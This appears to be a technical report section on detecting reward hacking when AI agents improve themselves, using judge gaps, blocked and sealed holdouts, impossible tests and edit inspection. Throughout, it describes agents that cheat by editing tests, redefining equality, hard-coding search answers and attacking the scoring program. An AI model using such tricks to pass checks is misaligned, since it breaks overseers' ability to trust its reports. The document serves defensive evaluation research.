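Researchers now use the gap between two judges' scores to measure reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant amount, so only a widening gap counts as a sign of hacking. But if the model learns to exploit a weakness that both judges share, both scores rise and the gap may not widen.

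*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges a related limit. It checks the training judge against a panel of three leading models from different families and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. Because the training judge and the panel use the same prompts and criteria, a gap between their scores can reveal only the training judge's own mistakes. If a criterion rewards the wrong thing, a model can satisfy it and score well with every judge.

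If the second judge is added to the gate, so that both must approve an edit, an edit that fools only one of them fails. The false gains that still pass are those that fool both judges, in the bottom right cell of the table, and a long search has many chances to find one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that using different seeds or models in a group of reward models doesn't guarantee different errors in the answers an optimiser reaches.

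A different kind of grader is more likely to make different errors, as EvilGenie's judges did when they caught programs that had passed the held-out tests. *PROBE* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a fixed rule exposed a judge's mistakes. It trains an auditor, a model that tries to get other agents to break set policies, and a language-model judge supplied part of the reward. During one training run, the judge's reports of agents making changes without the user's confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A fixed rule for detecting such changes confirmed none of these reports.

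A rule like this can miss real violations, but human labels also suggest that the judge reported too many. *PROBE* reports that two of its researchers checked about 200 cases across four policies and found violations in 20% of them, while the judge had reported violations in 77%.

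## How to choose splits that expose gaming and how to use them in a gate

A holdout can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut raises the score less there than it did during the search. Developers can look for such a holdout in four steps.

1. List the ways an agent could score well without doing the task. Transcripts of successful runs are a good source. So is a separate agent with instructions to look for exploits, which is how the developers of *MiMo-V2.6* found theirs.
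2. For each shortcut, find a variable that changes its payoff. Searching the version history pays only if the repository contains later versions of the code. Looking up a customer pays only if the training data include that customer.
3. Hold out whole blocks of that variable, so that the shortcut works in the search data but fails, or works less often, in the block.
4. Score the candidate and the incumbent on the blocks and on a random holdout. A lead that shrinks or disappears on a block is the warning sign.

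Holding out whole groups is the best-established step. Ecologists and medical researchers do it, and *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) mentions similar customs in chemistry, where researchers split molecules by core structure, and in cell biology, where they split by experimental batch. Comparing the result with a random split is also routine. But the first two steps depend on judgement, and no study described above has tried all four steps in a gate for AI agents, so the procedure as a whole is an inference from separate findings.

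Sometimes a developer can switch the shortcut off. Wahi did this by deleting the leaked answers and rescoring the agent on the same 47 cases. If the change doesn't also get in the way of honest work, running the same tasks with and without the shortcut is better than any split, because the tasks can't differ in difficulty.

### Splits by source, date, combination and environment

| What is new in the held-out block | Shortcut it can expose | Shortcut it misses |
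|---|---|---|
| Sources, such as repositories, users or hospitals | Looking up a known source or copying from a near-duplicate | A trick that works in every source |
| Dates | Recalling or finding answers that already existed during the search | A flaw in the grader or answer format that persists over time |
| Combinations of familiar features | Handling each feature separately | A trick that ignores the features altogether |
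| Environment or grader | Exploiting one tool, file layout or judge | A weakness that both environments or graders share |

A split by source can still leave copies of a task on both sides. Prasad and colleagues planted near-duplicate rows without identifiers, so grouping rows by identifier would not have caught them. They also cite research in which rewording a test item was enough to get it past text-matching filters. Developers therefore have to compare the content of tasks across the split, such as the code that two fixes change, and remove close matches.

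A group split doesn't always reveal more than an ordinary holdout. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that rewrite an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around its model. The agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects, and the result has to pass the project's tests and withstand a known attack. Each system searched on 30 tasks. The researchers scored the final agents on 30 new tasks with crash types that had occurred in the search, and on 30 with other crash types. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks on which the attack failed, averaged over three runs.

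| System | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar crash types | New tasks, unfamiliar crash types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-Harness | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Yu and colleagues' system | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system for self-rewriting agents, had produced agents with hard-coded guesses about the search tasks. One assumed that every bug was a certain kind of invalid memory read. The gain had already vanished on familiar crash types, where such a guess might have been expected to keep working. The guesses were apparently narrower than the crash types, so an ordinary holdout would have been enough to reject them. Each task is worth 3.3 points, so the results can't show whether the unfamiliar types revealed anything further.

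Splitting by date works only if the environment contains nothing newer than the task. Suppose the holdout contains only bugs that users reported after the search ended. An agent can still copy a fix if its repository includes later versions of the code or if it can reach the internet. Newer tasks may also be harder or easier than older ones, so the comparison with the incumbent is especially important.

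*SpecBench* splits by combination, with the drawback that a low score can also mean that the combinations are hard.

Changing the environment is easy when an agent's improvements consist mostly of text. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu et al., 2026) improved an agent's skills in one framework, then moved them to four others. On three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 framework-benchmark pairs and stayed the same in the other. The largest rise, from 45.0% to 80.0%, was on a spreadsheet benchmark. This is good evidence that the gains didn't depend on a quirk of the original framework. But the tasks and their correct answers stayed the same, so a shortcut in either could have survived the move.

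Yu and colleagues also held out an entire benchmark. They took an agent that had improved on the C and C++ projects and tested it on web applications, where success again meant code that worked and resisted attack. It succeeded on 57.1% of tasks, compared with 42.9% before improvement. An agent from Meta-Harness, another earlier system, scored 39.3%. That is about one task below the starting score, and honest specialisation could cause such a drop as easily as gaming.

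### Tests that contradict the specification

Developers can also write tests that no honest agent can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing coding tasks and alters their tests to contradict the specification. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the specification requires 4. In the conflicting version, the original test remains and a copy expects a different result. The agent has instructions to stop and report any faulty test instead of writing code to pass it.

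Every pass on these tasks is unearned, as with Anthropic's unsolvable problems. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. These models date from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

The conflicting tasks provide stronger evidence than the one-off tasks because nobody can honestly satisfy two tests that contradict each other, while an honest programmer might accept one odd test if the bug report is vague. To remove bad alterations, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the official fix and on the unchanged code, and dropped a task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way.

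The agents cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for them, counting calls so that the same input could produce different outputs, or redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded. A special case for one test input should fail on new inputs. But a program that redefines equality could pass any number of randomly held-out tests that compare its output in the same way.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the conditions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they cut it only from 66% to 54%, but an option to stop and ask for human help then lowered it to 9%. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and left scores on the original tasks about the same, but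 the other three cheating methods still worked.

A developer could add a set of impossible tasks to a gate and reject any candidate that passes more of them than the incumbent does. Both agents would need the same instructions and the same access to the tests. This check misses an agent that finds the official fix in the version history and copies it. The official fix fails the altered tests by design, so that agent will fail them too and look honest.

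### Hidden variants of the visible tests

A shortcut may depend on the exact wording or numbers in the visible tests. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, describes a method that changes these details in its hidden tests. The method turns a written specification into a prompt for an agent. One coding agent writes tests for each branch of the specification, and another rewrites the prompt until all the visible tests pass. Between 30% and 60% of the tests stay hidden. They include:

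- paraphrase tests, which make the same request in other words and so catch a prompt that reacts only to certain phrases;
- boundary tests, such as an order whose value is exactly at the limit for a refund;
- metamorphic tests, which change the input in a specified way and check that the output changes as it should.

Rehan tried the method three times on each of four agents, with jobs such as customer support and expense approval. Eleven of the 12 runs produced a prompt that passed every visible test, and these prompts passed an average of 97% of the hidden tests. After the requirements changed, only seven of 12 runs produced a prompt that passed every visible test for the new version, and those prompts passed 78% of the hidden tests.

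Some of that 22-point gap may not come from narrow prompts. Two runs failed because the tests contradicted one another, and hidden tests can contain the same kind of mistake. Rehan also didn't measure the hidden tests' effect separately from that of the method's other safeguards. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the tests and the prompts, it could misread the specification the same way in both, and the hidden tests wouldn't reveal the error.

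The method includes a check on the tests. Once a prompt is finished, a third coding agent writes damaged versions of it, such as one that skips identity checks, and the software checks whether each version fails at least one visible test. For the first set of requirements, the tests detected between 86% and 100% of the damaged versions, depending on the agent. In some runs they missed a version that invented numbers and one that skipped a required lookup. Developers could check a blocked holdout similarly, by planting a known shortcut in a copy of the incumbent and seeing whether the block reveals it.

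### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Bao and Barzilay designed an algorithm that searches for a revealing split. It starts from a random split and trains a model on one part. It then tests the model on the other part and trains a second model, the splitter, to predict which examples the first one got right. The splitter moves such examples into the training part, so that the test part fills up with examples that the first model gets wrong. The algorithm then trains a fresh model on the new training part and repeats the cycle until the gap between the two parts stops growing, usually within 50 rounds. The splitter minimises

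$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} + \Omega_1 + \Omega_2.$$

The first term is low when the splitter sends correctly predicted examples to the training set and the others to the test set. The other two terms rule out trivial splits. $\Omega_1$ keeps about 75% of the data in training, because any model does badly with too little data. $\Omega_2$ keeps the mix of labels similar in both sets, because a model trained only on positive examples would fail on negative ones.

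On MNLI, the sentence-pair data that McCoy and colleagues studied, a BERT model scored 79.4% on a random split and 27.8% on the learned split. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so the model was following a rule that was usually wrong on the test part. The rule involved negation. Without being told to look at negation, the algorithm had found a split where most pairs with a negation word were labeled "contradiction" in the training part and something else in the test part.

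A large gap on a learned split doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. The splitter has access to the labels, so it can also create a gap by putting mislabelled examples in the test part. The method also fails if the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, as with the COVID-19 X-rays whose source always matched the diagnosis.

Each round also requires training a new model, which would take a lot of compute if every round meant a new search for a better agent. It would take less compute to look only at the tasks where the candidate and the incumbent get different results, and ask which properties separate the candidate's wins from its losses. In the invented example from earlier, the presence of the shortcut separates them completely. Like the original algorithm, this method can't find a shortcut that works on every task.

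*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2020) describes splits that don't target a particular shortcut. Single elements, such as words and grammatical rules, appear at nearly the same frequency in the training and test sets, but their combinations differ as much as possible. Models that scored above 95% on a random split of the same questions scored below 20% on these splits. New words can't explain the drop, because the elements are familiar from training. Developers could build similar splits for agents if they can list the elements of a task, such as its tools and operations.

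Plotting score against distance also requires no hypothesis about the shortcut. Ecologists do this by repeating buffered tests with wider and wider buffers. For an agent, developers could rank the held-out tasks by their similarity to the search tasks and plot the candidate's lead over the incumbent along that ranking. A lead that fades with distance suggests that the candidate learned something local to the search tasks, but a constant lead could come from real skill or from a trick that works everywhere. Developers could then use kNNDM to find which part of the curve resembles the conditions of use.

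### A gate with two conditions

Let $d_R$ be the candidate's lead over the incumbent on a random holdout and $d_b$ its lead on block $b$. A gate that uses both would accept a candidate only if

$$d_R \ge \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \min_b d_b \ge -\varepsilon.$$

The candidate must gain at least $\theta$ overall and must not lose more than $\varepsilon$ on its worst block. The first condition rejects changes that help only on the search tasks. The second rejects changes that improve the overall score but lose too much on a block where a shortcut doesn't work. Developers have to score the same version of the candidate on both sets.

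No study above has tested this rule against gaming, but Jiang and colleagues use a similar one. Their gate accepts an edit if accuracy doesn't fall on the current batch of 40 training tasks and falls by no more than 2.5 points (one task) on each of the two previous batches. They designed it to stop an agent from losing skills it already had. The batches come from a random shuffle, so a shared shortcut would raise the score on all of them. To detect gaming, the batches would have to differ in how much the shortcut raises the score.

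Blocks make a score less precise. Suppose a holdout has 200 tasks from 10 repositories, 20 from each, and an agent passes 60% of them. Results within a repository tend to be alike, with a correlation of 0.2. The number of independent tasks that would provide the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{200}{1 + 19 \times 0.2} \approx 42,$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per repository and $\rho$ is the correlation. The same formula gave the effective number of judges earlier. The standard error rises from 3.5 points to 7.6.

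Adding more tasks from the same repositories would hardly help. Doubling the holdout to 400 tasks from those 10 repositories lowers the standard error only to 7.3 points, whereas spreading the original 200 tasks over 40 repositories lowers it to 4.6. These figures apply when one agent's pass rate is used to estimate how it would do in similar repositories. The choice of repositories affects a comparison between two agents on the same tasks less, because a hard repository lowers both scores.

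The condition on the worst block can also reject an improved agent that has bad luck in one of 10 repositories. The table gives the approximate chance that each of two candidates meets the second condition. The first is the gaming candidate from earlier, whose true success rate is 55% compared with the incumbent's 60%. In this example, its shortcut works on every task in three repositories and nowhere else. The second is an honest candidate that solves 65% of the tasks in every repository.

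| Largest loss allowed in any repository | Honest, 20 tasks per repository | Gaming, 20 tasks per repository | Honest, 200 tasks per repository | Gaming, 200 tasks per repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2% | under 1% | 50% | under 1% |
| 5 points | 10% | 2% | 84% | 1% |
| 10 points | 26% | 7% | 99% | 34% |

In this example, the rule needs 2,000 tasks, or 200 per repository, to work. With only 20 per repository, it rejects nearly everything. With 200 and an allowance of 5 points, it accepts most honest improvements and almost never passes the gaming candidate. A gate that used only a random holdout of this size would nearly always pass that candidate.

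Developers can reduce the noise in each block's score by using fewer, larger blocks. If they suspect the shortcut and can tell which seven repositories lack it, they can combine those into one block of 1,400 tasks. The gaming candidate's 5-point deficit is then 2.7 standard errors, compared with 1 in a single repository. It therefore helps to list suspected shortcuts before choosing the blocks.

The two-condition gate works badly if the incumbent already relies on a shortcut, because removing the shortcut may lower the score on the random holdout. Bao and Barzilay used their learned splits to train a model that recognises blond hair in face photographs, a task where a model can use gender as a shortcut. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 41.1% to 83.3%, but average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 87.2%, so the gate would have rejected the better-balanced model. Once developers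 discover a shortcut, they should change the tests so that using it no longer raises the score and then rescore the incumbent, or go back to a version from before the shortcut appeared.

### When the blocked holdout becomes the target

Optimisers and developers can learn to exploit a blocked holdout too. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about images. To expose models that guess the answer from the first few words of the question, its designers sorted the questions into 65 types by those words, then redistributed them so that common answers to a type in training became rare in the test.

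This created a new shortcut, because the test frequencies were roughly the inverse of the training frequencies. If most training questions of one type had the answer "yes", a model could do well on the test by answering "no". Most published methods relied on knowing how the designers had built the split. Almost all also used the test set to choose between versions of a model, because the benchmark had no official validation set.

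Teney and colleagues built deliberately useless baselines to show how little skill a good score required. One ignores the image and draws answers at random, with the training frequencies inverted. On some types of question, the baselines beat the best published results.

The usual check on ordinary data didn't reveal the problem because researchers first retrained their models on a more balanced version of the data. A method that inverts the training frequencies has little effect when those frequencies are nearly equal. When Teney and colleagues scored models on ordinary data without retraining them, performance dropped significantly. The two-condition gate must therefore score the same version of the candidate on both holdouts.

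Developers can make blocks harder to exploit by sealing and rotating them. Sealing means neither the optimiser nor the people who guide it see the block's tasks, its scores or the rule that defines it. Hiding only the tasks would not have protected VQA-CP, because its weakness was the published rule. If the gate returns only "accept" or "reject", each candidate reveals at most one bit of information about the block. Rotation means retiring a block after a set number of decisions, adding it to the search data, and sealing a new one. This remedy follows from research on reused holdouts, but it has not been tested for blocks of agent tasks, and developers can run out of new blocks.

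Sealing also requires technical barriers. Rehan stores the hidden tests where the agent rewriting the prompt cannot reach them, and runs them in a separate environment. Yu and colleagues disconnect each evaluation from the network and restore the scoring files after every edit. When they removed both protections, the agent directly targeted the scoring program, and the run reported 100% on every measure.

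### Inspecting the change itself

An honest candidate can fail a hard block through bad luck, as the table of acceptance chances shows. It can also fail because real improvements are often uneven, so an edit that helps with one programming language may slow the agent down in another. A failed block is therefore a reason to check the edit for what caused the loss.

Inspecting the records of an agent's work can also reveal gaming that a score hides. In one variant of Yu and colleagues' system, the optimiser could read the grader's raw error messages, and the software accepted any edit that didn't lower the share of working programs. The scoring files were protected. On the 30 search tasks, the agent's score for code that both worked and resisted the attack rose from 46.7% to 100%, but the records showed that the code wasn't secure.

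Jiang and colleagues inspect every edit before testing it. A language model scores each edit from 0 to 1 on how much it copies failed training questions and their answers into the agent's files. The gate rejects edits that score above 0.8 or add more than five worked examples. The optimiser may revise a rejected edit a limited number of times. On a set of questions about telecom networks, the agent started at 43.4% and finished at 86.9% with this inspection and 80.1% without it.

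That result comes from one dataset and one model, and it doesn't show how many bad edits the inspection caught or how many good ones it rejected. The inspection also looks mainly for item-specific exploits. An instruction to search the version history contains no training question or answer, so it would probably pass.

Yu and colleagues' judge checks for a wider range of problems. It reads the edit and the optimiser's stated diagnosis, and estimates the risk that the edit fits only the search tasks. They don't show it the records of failed tasks, because almost any edit can look principled next to a real failure it addresses.

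To calibrate the judge, they planted one fault at a time in copies of five accepted edits. The most obvious faults name a particular repository or task. Subtler ones tune a setting to the search tasks, and the subtlest exploit the scoring rule or follow a policy that is sensible only for the search tasks. They also planted changes that look suspicious but are sound, such as a tool named after the benchmark that works anywhere. They describe this test in detail but give no detection rates.

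The nearest available figures come from Zhong and colleagues, who had language models look for cheating in agents' attempts at the impossible tasks. The models detected 86–89% of the cheating on the short programming problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. An edit to an agent's instructions is usually shorter than a full attempt at a task, which should make it easier to check. But a harmless-looking instruction may lead to gaming only once the agent acts on it, so an inspector should read some of the candidate's transcripts as well as the edit.
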